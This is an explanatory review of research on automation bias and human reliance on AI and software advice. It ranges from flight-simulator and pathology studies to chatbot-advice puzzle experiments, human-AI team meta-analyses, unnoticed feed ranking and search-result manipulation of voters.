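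If sharing responsibility makes people careless, pairs should make more errors than people working alone. Skitka tested this with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs, all using an automated aid. The pairs made about as many errors as the individuals. Perhaps having a second person to check reduced errors and sharing responsibility increased them by a similar amount, but the experiment can't distinguish that from neither having any effect.

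If this explanation is right, making people accountable should also reduce automation bias. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for their performance were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors, but imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect. Kupfer and colleagues (2023) likewise found that stressing responsibility did not make people selecting job candidates check the software's recommendations more thoroughly. Conscientious people may both feel accountable and check more, without one causing the other.

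The remaining explanation is that people are busy with something else. The 1993 experiment supports this directly, because participants stopped missing failures once monitoring was their only task. A driver has to watch the road while her app gives directions, and Ruth is thinking about the parent she is writing to. But competing tasks can't be the whole cause, because Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in people who had only one task. They connected it with mental load, which a single difficult task can also create.

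Some apparent automation bias may also be a preference for doing something over doing nothing. In the story about the car, Skitka varied which source indicated a problem. When it was safe to pull over, the students tended to follow whichever source indicated that they should stop, even if it was the less reliable one. In the flight simulator, the aid's wrong instructions were to act, while the gauges usually indicated that people should do nothing or something different. Some of the students who followed wrong instructions might have followed a human voice or a faulty gauge just as readily.

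### Attention as the common factor

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explained automation bias mainly in terms of attention. Researchers had mostly studied it separately from complacency, which means checking an automated system less often than its error rate and the stakes call for. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap.

In this account, a person with several things to do moves some attention away from the automated task. When nothing goes wrong, they learn that checking is unnecessary and check even less. They become more careful again only if they notice a failure. If the system then overlooks a problem, they miss it too, which is an omission error. If it gives wrong advice, they follow it, which is a commission error. Personality, workload and the system's reliability influence how much attention shifts.

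Parasuraman and Manzey's account also covers people who do check the information available to them. In some experiments, participants called up everything they needed to see that an automated diagnosis was wrong, but still accepted the diagnosis. Parasuraman and Manzey suggested that these participants had looked at the information without taking it in. This would explain the pilots' false memories better than a simple failure to check. It also makes the theory harder to refute, because both looking away and looking without noticing count as failures of attention. Researchers can distinguish the two by recording where people look, but the recordings can't establish what people took in.

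Complacency and automation bias can still occur separately. A driver who never checks her fuel gauge because the car has a warning light is complacent if the light fails often enough to matter, even if she has not yet followed wrong advice or run out of petrol. Someone else can check every recommendation but still give one too much weight after finding evidence against it. Romeo and Conti use the two terms interchangeably, as earlier reviewers did, so their conclusions don't always show whether people failed to check or misjudged what they found.

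Anchoring is the tendency of an initial piece of information to pull later judgements towards it. For example, a house buyer who sees a high asking price may offer more than she would have otherwise. A number from software can have the same effect, so anchoring can contribute to automation bias, though an anchored person may still reach the right decision.

Cognitive offloading means using an outside tool to carry part of a mental task while still directing it. Ruth offloads when she adds up the cost of a school trip on a calculator. She decides which numbers to enter and would notice if the bus came to £40,000. Automation bias would begin if she accepted that total because the calculator displayed it. (Shaw and Nave's term "cognitive surrender", for adopting an AI system's answer with little or no scrutiny, describes something close to this. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting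 an algorithm's advice although it is better than the alternative.)

### A stricter test

Most experiments measure automation bias by how often people agree with wrong advice, which overstates the bias. Suppose 100 people answer a question with the help of software that gives the wrong answer, and 50 of them give that answer too. If 30 would have given the same wrong answer on their own, the software misled only 20.

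In a stricter test, each person decides alone, then sees the advice and decides again. The test counts only cases in which wrong advice leads someone to change a right answer to a wrong one, which medical researchers call negative consultations. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt recommended this measure in their 2012 review, *Automation bias*, and reported rates of 6 to 11 per cent in studies from several medical specialties. According to a pooled estimate from the same field, wrong advice from decision software raises a clinician's risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent. That is a relative increase, so a clinician who would have been wrong in 20 cases out of 100 would be wrong in about 25.

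Goddard and colleagues concluded that experience and confidence in one's own judgement tend to protect people from automation bias, while a trusting disposition, heavy workloads, complex tasks and time pressure make it more likely. Most of the software they covered predates current AI.

Romeo and Conti updated the evidence with 35 experiments published between 2015 and April 2025. These had 19,774 participants, 9,000 of them from a single study of aircraft identification. Healthcare was the most common setting, with 11 studies. The reviewers confirmed trust and task complexity as the main influences on automation bias and described professional experience as the most important protection against it. They found less support for confidence as a protection, since inexperienced clinicians could be confident and still follow wrong advice.

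Experience doesn't protect people completely. In a study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), wrong suggestions from AI reduced the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists from about 80 per cent to 20, and that of the most experienced group from 82 per cent to 46. These drops are far larger than Goddard and colleagues' 6 to 11 per cent, but the figures measure different things. Dratsch and colleagues measured accuracy on the cases where the AI was wrong, whereas the strict test counts changes of mind, often as a share of all cases, including those where the AI was right.

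Three of the 35 papers found no automation bias. In one, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) asked people to decide whether to renew teachers' contracts. Participants followed an algorithm's advice selectively, and were more inclined to dismiss teachers with low scores if the teachers had Moroccan-sounding names. Studies of police officers and of mental health diagnosis also found that people mainly accepted advice that agreed with what they already thought. Romeo and Conti reply that this selective use of advice can't explain cases like the radiologists who followed advice they rated poorly. Both patterns may be real, and if so, researchers who test only advice that participants find plausible could mistake one for the other.

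Nearly all of this evidence comes from professional work or from laboratory tasks that imitate it. Romeo and Conti cite research by Banker and Khetani (2019) in which consumers relied too much on algorithms for choices that were matters of preference. Romeo and Conti also found no sign that risk has much influence on automation bias. It is therefore plausible that the same thing happens when people choose films or shoes, but hardly anyone has applied the strict test there, because it is difficult to say which film was the right choice.

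### Twenty-eight pathology experts

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, applied the strict test in pathology and measured anchoring separately. They asked 28 experts, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts assessed the same images again, this time with predictions from an AI system. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

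An estimate counted as right if it was on the correct side of 25 per cent, the share of tumour cells that a common DNA test requires. In 560 judgements made with AI, the experts moved their estimate across that threshold towards the AI's prediction 67 times. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in the other 38, which is the 7 per cent of all judgements that the researchers report.

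The 7 per cent is a share of all 560 judgements, including those where a negative consultation was impossible because the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. The rate among the remaining judgements must have been higher. On the other hand, the experts never repeated the task without AI. People don't give exactly the same estimate twice, so some correct judgements would probably have become wrong two weeks later even without AI.

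To measure anchoring, Rosbach and colleagues calculated how much each expert's final estimate depended on the earlier one and on the AI's prediction. Leaving out a constant, the result was:

final estimate = 0.55 × own earlier estimate + 0.44 × AI's prediction

Suppose 22 per cent of the cells in an image are tumour cells. An expert who first estimates 20 per cent, then sees an AI prediction of 40, would move to about 29. That crosses the 25 per cent line, so she fails the strict test. Now suppose the true figure is 45 per cent, her first estimate is 50 and the AI predicts 70. She would move to about 58. The pull is just as strong and her estimate is further from the truth, but the strict test doesn't count it because she is still correctly above 25 per cent.

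Time pressure raised the weight on the AI's prediction from 0.41 to 0.48. There were 19 negative consultations both with and without time pressure, but the estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points with it and 19 without it. With so few cases, that difference is only suggestive. The weights may also exaggerate anchoring. The AI and the experts looked at the same images, so an expert's second estimate would tend to resemble the AI's prediction somewhat even if the expert had never seen that prediction.

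### How much trust would be right?

The word "bias" implies that people trust software more than they should, but many studies never specify how much trust is warranted. Moray and Inagaki made this objection to research on complacency in 2000. Even someone who monitors a system as well as possible will miss some failures, because nobody can look at everything at once. Missing a failure therefore doesn't prove that a person was complacent.

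The same applies to following wrong advice. If software is right more often than Ruth and she can't tell which of its answers are wrong, she does best to accept them all. She will then make every commission error available to her, and by the strict test she will look badly biased. Checking is worthwhile only if

cost of checking < chance that the advice is wrong × harm from following it

and if the check would reveal the mistake. With an aid that is wrong 6 per cent of the time, a check has to cost less than about a seventeenth of the harm it could prevent.

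By this standard, the pathology experts may have used the AI sensibly. Rosbach and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that it is rational to give independent, well-meant advice about half the weight, and the experts gave the AI's advice slightly less. Their estimates became more accurate on average, and they gave less weight to the AI's worse predictions, although they did not ignore them. The 38 negative consultations were real mistakes, but they don't show that the experts would have done better overall by trusting the AI less.

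The case for calling it bias is stronger in the flight simulator. Skitka told the students that the gauges were always right, so they could have settled any disagreement with the aid by glancing at the gauges. This would have taken little effort, since the students without the aid had to watch the gauges constantly and their tracking was no worse. That comparison group provides the missing standard because it shows what people could easily have noticed. The driver who passes two road-closed signs is in a similar position, because she has already seen better evidence than the app has.

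Most everyday cases are less clear. Companies rarely publish how often their software gets a route, a spam decision or a written answer wrong, and users seldom find out what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Even a careful user would therefore have trouble judging how much to rely on such software.

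## How far people follow AI advice, and when they should

In three experiments reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), 1,372 people answered seven reasoning puzzles, and most of them could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o next to each question. The researchers used hidden instructions to make the chatbot answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly, at random, with a short explanation either way.

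The puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents. Whenever Shaw and Nave's assistant was wrong, it gave the tempting answer.

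### Seven puzzles with an unreliable assistant

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult the assistant, which they did on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed its advice 92.7 per cent of the time when it was right and 79.8 per cent of the time when it was wrong.

The people working alone answered 45.8 per cent of the questions correctly. People with the assistant got 71.0 per cent right on questions where its answer was right and 31.5 per cent where its answer was wrong. (Both figures include questions on which they didn't consult it.)

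Having the assistant also made people more confident. Average confidence was 65.3 out of 100 among those working alone and 77.0 among those with the assistant. Accuracy rose by only 5 or 6 points, to about 51 per cent, because the assistant's advice was wrong about as often as it was right. People who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. Those who trusted AI more followed more of the wrong advice, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed less.

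In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave about half of the 485 participants 30 seconds per question. Everyone could use an AI assistant on all but one question, placed at random. The time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent on that question and from 51.9 to 38.9 per cent on the others, so having the assistant did not protect people from time pressure on average. It did help frequent users when its advice was right: despite the limit, they answered 71.3 per cent of those questions correctly, compared with only 12.1 per cent when the advice was wrong. People under time pressure did not follow wrong advice more often (72.3 per cent, compared with 74.6 without a limit). Unfinished answers were counted as wrong, which may account for part of the drop in accuracy.

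In the third experiment, about half of 450 people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every question whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the wrong advice, so they still followed it more than half the time, but the rest, who got neither money nor feedback, rejected only 20.0 per cent. The first group also followed right advice slightly more often, 92.2 per cent of the time compared with 87.6 per cent, so they had become more selective, not just more suspicious. The same people got both the money and the feedback, so the experiment can't show which made the difference.

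### How reliable the assistant has to be

Access to the assistant raised accuracy when it was right and lowered it when it was wrong, so whether access helps overall depends on how often it is right. Let p be that proportion. Using the figures from the first experiment, people do better with the assistant than without it if

71.0p + 31.5(1 − p) > 45.8

which simplifies to 39.5p > 14.3, or p > 0.36. An assistant that is right more than about 36 per cent of the time would improve people's scores, even though they follow four-fifths of its wrong advice.

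This calculation assumes that people behave the same way however reliable the assistant is, and they probably wouldn't. If the assistant were wrong nine times out of ten, many would notice and stop asking it. If it were almost always right, they would probably check less and catch fewer of its mistakes, as people did when they got used to an automated engine monitor.

Someone who copies every answer scores the same as the assistant, so she benefits whenever it is right more often than the 45.8 per cent she would manage alone. Without a time limit, frequent users in the second experiment got 80.0 per cent correct with right advice and 20.4 per cent with wrong advice. This puts their break-even point at about 44 per cent, close to the limit for someone who copies everything. Greater trust therefore raises the break-even point only slightly from 36 per cent.

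The threshold depends more on how well people do alone. The third experiment allows the same calculation for people with and without money and feedback.

| Group | Correct alone | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third, no money or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third, money and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

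People given money and feedback used the assistant better, but they also solved more puzzles without it, so it had to be more reliable to be worth having. The 53 per cent figure is a rough estimate because it rests on one unaided question per person. The margin of error on that question alone means the figure could be anywhere from 34 to 71 per cent.

All these figures treat every mistake as equally harmful. When a wrong answer would do much more harm than a right one would do good, a person needs a different calculation and may prefer not to answer.

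### How many answers the wrong advice spoiled

Shaw and Nave interpret their results as cognitive surrender, meaning that people barely scrutinised the answers they adopted. Across all three experiments combined, when people consulted the assistant and got wrong advice, they followed it in 73.2 per cent of cases, which Shaw and Nave classify as surrender. People rejected the advice and answered correctly in another 19.7 per cent, and rejected it but still answered wrongly in the remaining 7.1 per cent.

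But that group includes people who would have given the tempting answer anyway. We can estimate how common this was from the results of people who worked alone. In the first experiment, access to the assistant lowered accuracy by 14.3 points on questions with wrong advice, but people consulted it on only 52.8 per cent of them. If the assistant had no effect when people didn't consult it, the whole drop came from the questions where they did, and accuracy on those fell by 14.3 / 0.528, or about 27 points.

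Out of 100 consultations that produced wrong advice, people followed the advice in about 80. It turned a right answer into a wrong one in only about 27, after subtracting any changes in the other direction. In the other 53 or so, people would probably have been wrong without it. That rate of added errors is still high, but it is only about a third of the rate at which people followed the wrong advice.

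Another possibility is that people consulted the assistant when they were stuck and had no answer of their own to defend. The results offer little support for this. Right advice that people followed accounts for 0.544 × 92.7, or about 50, of the 71.0 points they scored on questions with right advice. The other 21 points came from the 45.6 per cent of questions on which they didn't consult it, so they got about 45 per cent of those right. That is almost the same as the 45.8 per cent scored by people without the assistant. If people had saved it for the questions that were hardest for them, they would have done better on the rest. (Two tendencies could also have cancelled out, because people who feel sure of the tempting answer have no reason to ask.)

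How carefully people considered the advice is harder to establish, because Shaw and Nave recorded their answers, not the thinking behind them. The third experiment is the best evidence that people had been careless. When offered money and feedback, people rejected twice as much wrong advice, so some of those who normally followed it could have found the mistake. But the feedback also revealed that the assistant was unreliable, which people without feedback had no easy way to learn. And people who gain nothing from a correct answer may reasonably decide not to put effort into a puzzle. Philosopher Neil Levy (2022) argues in *What does the CRT measure?* that even poor scores on the original test may result from rational processes.

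### Giving up "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave's experiments did not measure whether people declined to answer. Outside the laboratory, declining is often the best choice, but chatbots answer almost any question, with "few markers of doubt", as Shaw told Wharton Executive Education (2026).

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied how people respond to AI advice in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's kit in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and participants could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know. Some could also consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online so that the model would make up answers, and its answers were almost always wrong.

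In the last three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. In the fifth experiment, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, as AI answers do above search results.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
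| 1 | No | 36% | 6% | | |
| 2 | No | 44% | 3% | | |
| 3 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 3 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 4 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 4 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 5 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 5 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI almost stopped saying "I don't know", whether they asked for its answer or were shown it without asking. They also gave fewer correct answers than people without it, although they attempted more questions. The AI must therefore have led some people to give up answers they knew or could have guessed. In the third experiment, when no money was at stake, people's average confidence rose from 29.6 out of 100 to 75.9 with AI.

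When people had the AI, money made them consult it less and get more answers right. Money also made people more willing to decline, but only modestly, with or without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had expected the AI to weaken this second effect but found no sign that it did.

Under the payment rule, a person should answer only if she is more than 50 per cent sure of being right. In the fourth experiment, people without AI got 27 per cent right and about 32 per cent wrong, which would cost them about 3 cents over six questions. People with AI got 16 per cent right and about 76 per cent wrong, which would cost them about 36 cents. When no money was at stake, people lost nothing by answering wrongly, so we can learn less from those conditions about whether they were unwise to answer.

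Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the advice can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that. Someone who has usually received correct answers to factual questions from chatbots can reasonably expect a correct answer about a film. She also can't check the colour of a cartoon turtle by thinking harder, as she could check the price of a ball with a simple sum.

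The experiments show that people are no more cautious about a chatbot's answer when the subject is obscure. They can't show how harmful this is in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions the AI would get wrong. When the researchers tried newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all of them failed the hardest question but often got the others right. If an AI is usually right, people who give its answer instead of saying "I don't know" will usually be right too. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

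### Aversion and appreciation

People sometimes reject software's output even when it is correct. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

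The crew's mistake is an example of algorithm aversion, a term that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Participants chose whether to tie their pay to forecasts by a statistical model or by a person. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person. People lost confidence in the model faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

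In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore asked people to make estimates, such as how popular a song would become, and then gave them advice. People gave the advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than another person. This preference is known as algorithm appreciation.

The two results are compatible because the experiments differed in what participants knew and what they compared. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants became averse to the model after seeing it err, whereas Logg and colleagues' participants had seen no errors. The preference for algorithms also weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, so they may prefer an algorithm's estimate to a stranger's but still prefer their own to either. It was also weaker among experienced forecasters.

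Seeing software make errors doesn't always turn people against its advice. Shaw and Nave's participants who got feedback could tell that the assistant was often wrong, yet they followed more of its correct advice than participants without feedback did. They didn't have to trust or distrust the assistant as a whole because they could check each answer against the puzzle, whereas people can't check a forecast until the event has happened.

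Kahn and colleagues tested whether people respond to the kind of adviser or to information about its reliability. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had attended university. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing.

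Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, but it made little difference whether the adviser was described as an AI or a person. Neither the testing claim nor the type of adviser made a significant difference to the public. This suggests that when people pay attention to evidence of reliability, the label "AI" may stop mattering much. In this experiment, though, the testing claim didn't indicate better advice, because the researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

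Cadets were also less likely than the public to accept wrong advice from the AI. In the easier rounds, where participants could see everything they needed to identify the aircraft, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of all trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. For trials in which the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 and 18 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

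Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the gap, though they say they can't prove it. The groups also differed in when they took part, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and in how well they did the task. In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent, barely better than chance. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference in skill, and knowledge of AI did not predict who made the error.

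The study's figure for how often people rejected right advice is probably much too high. It reports a rate of about 45 per cent of trials in both groups, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. But the public's total of 1,592 trials is about the number expected for all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was right in about half of those. The 718 reported rejections would then be roughly 90 per cent of the cases with right advice. The count appears to include people who kept their answer because it was already right.

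### Appropriate reliance

Kahn and colleagues sort responses to advice into four groups, based on whether the advice is right and whether the person follows it. Appropriate reliance means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, as far as people can tell the two apart, since they can't be expected to spot a mistake they have no way to detect. By this standard, following a wrong answer about a ball's price is a clearer failure than following one about a cartoon turtle.

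A high follow rate doesn't show that people rely on software too much. Participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment rejected 7.3 per cent of right advice and 20.2 per cent of wrong advice. At those rates, people using an assistant that is right 95 per cent of the time would reject about seven right answers (0.95 × 7.3) and one wrong one (0.05 × 20.2) in every 100, so they would do better to follow all its advice.

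More generally, rejecting advice at those rates pays only if

20.2(1 − p) > 7.3p

which means that the assistant must be right less than about 73 per cent of the time. Even this is generous, because it assumes that everyone who rejects wrong advice then finds the right answer. With money and feedback, the participants rejected 7.8 per cent of right advice and 42.3 per cent of wrong advice, which raises the limit to about 84 per cent. The same behaviour therefore amounts to relying too much on an assistant that is right half the time and too little on one that is right 95 per cent of the time.

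The difference between the follow rates for right and wrong advice is more informative than either rate alone, because it shows how well people tell the two apart. It was about 13 points in the first experiment. In the third, it was 8 points without money or feedback and 35 with them. Someone who follows 90 per cent of all advice, right or wrong, is no better at telling the two apart than someone who follows 10 per cent. Which of them does better depends on how often the adviser is right.

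This also explains why resisting advice can be wise in one experiment and a mistake in another. Logg and colleagues found that experienced forecasters gave an algorithm's advice less weight than other people did, and were less accurate as a result. The cadets lost nothing by ignoring their advice, because it was right only half the time on questions with two possible answers, which is no better than guessing.

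### When people have the final say

If someone can recognise an AI's mistakes, the two together should do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis that statistically combined the results of 106 experiments. The experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, measured how well people and AI did alone and together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

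On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.64 of a standard deviation, a unit based on how widely scores vary. But they did worse, by 0.23, than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone, so leaving the task entirely to the better one would have helped more.

Whether combining people with AI improved performance depended strongly on which was better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, which used the same kind of participants and an equally accurate AI for both.

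| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photos | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who are good at a task may also be good at judging when to trust the AI. On the bird task, people corrected many of the AI's mistakes and accepted many of its corrections. On the review task, they would have scored 4 points higher by accepting all of the AI's answers. Both tasks left plenty of room for improvement. If people and the AI had made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would have been right about 95 per cent of the birds and 88 per cent of the reviews.

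This makes it hard to decide when to override software, because people most need help with tasks they are bad at, and their overrides are least likely to be correct on those tasks. The cadets' resistance to wrong advice fits this pattern, since they were much better than the public at identifying aircraft.

Most of the AI in that analysis classified or predicted things instead of generating text or images. The same researchers published a successor about generative AI in October 2026. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 of a standard deviation. They did 0.35 of a standard deviation worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, although only 54 experiments had tested the AI by itself.

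The newer analysis calls for some caution because AI systems selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of this work. Smaller experiments also reported larger benefits from AI, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished. In both analyses, the comparison with "the better of the two" is slightly unfair to the combination, because luck tends to inflate the higher of two uncertain scores.

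Neither analysis implies that people should hand over every task on which AI scores higher. The experiments measured things like accuracy, speed and quality, mostly over a short period, and not whether people learned anything or kept their skills. Many everyday choices also have no score because they are matters of preference.

Splitting a task between a person and an AI may work better than letting one of them make every final decision. In the 2026 analysis, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of the work, although the experiments may have differed in other ways too. For a driver, that would mean accepting her app's travel-time forecasts and choosing the route herself.

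## What people do not notice

People can accept or reject advice only if they know they are getting it. Participants in the puzzle and aircraft experiments saw the recommendations they followed or rejected, but for much of her morning Ruth saw none. Her phone hid nine notifications without her input, and the bank's filter scored her coffee payment before she had put her card away.

People can fail to notice in three ways that they have handed a decision to software. They may not know that software is deciding. Ruth, for instance, may believe that her phone lists notifications in the order they arrive. They may know but pay no attention, as Ruth does with her spam filter. She last opened the spam folder in spring. Or they may not notice that the software changed their own choice, as may have happened when Ruth read the suggested reply "Sounds good!" and tapped it.

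Solving one of these problems doesn't necessarily solve the others. Ruth could read an article about spam filters and still never open her spam folder. And no matter how closely she reads a suggested reply, she won't find out what she would have written on her own.

### Knowing that software decides

Maese's *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It* reports on a Gallup survey of nearly 4,000 American adults from late 2024. Asked whether they had used a product with AI in the past week, 36 per cent said yes, 50 per cent said no and 14 per cent were unsure. Gallup also asked about six kinds of product that it counted as using AI: voice assistants, navigation apps, weather forecasts, social media, streaming services and online shops. Ninety-nine per cent had used at least one of them in the past week.

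Gallup concluded that 64 per cent of Americans don't realise they use AI. That figure adds the people who were unsure to those who said no, although an unsure person hasn't made a mistake. Someone who wonders whether her weather app counts may understand the matter better than someone who says yes without thinking. (The number is also easy to garble. Tech Brew's *Many Americans may not be aware they're using AI* reversed it, reporting that 64 per cent had said they used AI.)

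Counting weather forecasts as AI is also questionable. Gallup defined AI as "computer systems able to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence", but forecasters have long used computers to simulate the atmosphere, which nobody could do by hand. Leaving out weather forecasts changes little, though. Of the people who said they had used no AI, half had used five or six of the products and another 37 per cent had used three or four, so at least 87 per cent had used two or more products other than a weather forecast.

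A more serious problem is that the question measures whether people apply the label "AI", not whether they know that software is deciding. Tech Brew points out that people often use "AI" to mean only generative AI, such as chatbots. A driver who knows that her app calculates the route might answer no. Another person might answer yes because she uses ChatGPT, without knowing that software orders her feed. The share of people who don't know that software makes a particular decision could be well above or below 64 per cent.

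Voice assistants are more clearly AI. Of the people who said they had used no AI, 35 per cent had used an assistant such as Siri or Alexa that week. They make up between 17 and 18 per cent of all adults, which is a more cautious estimate of how many people fail to recognise AI when they use it, though they presumably knew they were talking to a machine.

A quiz about particular uses of AI avoids some of this difficulty, because people don't have to come up with the products on their own. According to Pew Research Center's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*, many Americans knew common ways they might encounter AI, but fewer could identify all six uses in the survey. Both surveys cover only the United States, so they are a poor guide to countries where people use different services or hear less about AI.

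Asking about one decision gives a clearer answer. For *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]* (2015), Eslami, Rickman and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users about how posts reached their feeds. Twenty-five of them (62.5 per cent) did not know that software was selecting the posts. An account of the research on Social Science Space describes this group as "not aware or uncertain", so it may include people who were unsure, as Gallup's 64 per cent does.

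The researchers then showed each participant two columns, one with everything their friends had posted and the other with only the posts Facebook had displayed. The length of the first column astonished people. Many who had not known that Facebook selected which posts to show were angry, especially when posts from close friends and family were missing. By the end of the study, though, most participants were satisfied with their feeds.

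Before they learned about Facebook's software, participants often blamed their friends for the missing posts. The paper's title quotes one who had concluded that a friendship wasn't very close. Noticing the friend's absence from the feed was little help to this person, who didn't know that the software had caused it.

The interviews took place in 2013 with only 40 people, so the 62.5 per cent figure is weak evidence about Facebook users now. Feed ranking has been widely publicised since then, so the share who have never heard of it has probably fallen.

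### Knowing without paying attention

People can know how a system works and still not think about that at the right moment. The students in the flight simulator knew that their aid could miss events, but they still relied on it to flag them.

Search engines have a similar effect. Most users would presumably agree, if asked, that software ordered the results. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015), Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson cite an analysis of about 300 million clicks in which the first result received 32.5 per cent and the second 17.6 per cent. The last result on the first page received 140 per cent more clicks than the first result on the second page. Those two results are adjacent in the ranking, so they probably differ little in relevance. The page break seems to have caused much of the difference in clicks, though hardly anyone would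 give it as a reason for choosing a source.

Following the order of search results is often sensible, since the top result usually answers a simple question. In *America's Digital Shield*, his testimony to the United States Senate, Epstein (2023) argues that people learn from thousands of such searches to trust whatever is at the top, and then apply the habit to questions without a single right answer, such as whom to vote for. In one experiment, his team placed the answers to simple questions at random positions in the list. Politically biased rankings then had less influence on participants, as one would expect if habit were part of the cause.

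### Search results in a biased order

Epstein and Robertson built an imitation search engine to test whether a ranking can change people's minds without their noticing. They asked Americans to choose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the candidates in Australia's 2010 election. Few participants knew anything about either candidate. They read short biographies and said how they would vote, then had up to 15 minutes to search 30 real web pages before voting again.

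All participants could open the same 30 pages. One group saw them ranked from most favourable to Gillard to most favourable to Abbott, another saw the reverse order, and a control group saw a mixed order. In the second and third experiments, the researchers disguised the bias by moving one page that favoured the other candidate up to fourth or third place. They used the third-place version again in a national online experiment.

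| Experiment | People who saw a biased order | Votes for the favoured candidate before | Votes after | Increase | Showed awareness of the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no disguise | 68 | 31 | 46 | 48.4% | 25% |
| 2, fourth place | 68 | 30 | 49 | 63.3% | 15% |
| 3, third place | 68 | 30 | 41 | 36.7% | 0% |
| National, third place | 1,400 | 701 | 961 | 37.1% | 8.6% |

The percentages in the "Increase" column are easy to misread because they are relative to the votes the favoured candidates started with. In the national experiment, those candidates gained 260 votes, which is 37.1 per cent of their original 701 but only about 19 per cent of the 1,400 people in it. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* (2025), a later paper in the same line of research, describes the original result as shifting "between 20% and 80% of undecided voters". The 80 per cent is the increase in votes for the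 favoured candidate among moderate Republicans. If half of them had supported that candidate to begin with, the ranking shifted 40 in every 100 of them.

The awareness figures are probably too low. The researchers avoided asking directly about bias, because a leading question can prompt people to claim they noticed it. Instead, they asked participants whether anything about the rankings had bothered them, and counted people as aware only if they said yes and then mentioned bias in their own words. Anyone who noticed the bias but didn't mind it, or didn't explain their answer, counted as unaware.

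Among the 1,280 people in the national experiment who showed no awareness, votes for the favoured candidate rose by 36.3 per cent. Some of them may have noticed more than they wrote down, but it is unlikely that most did.

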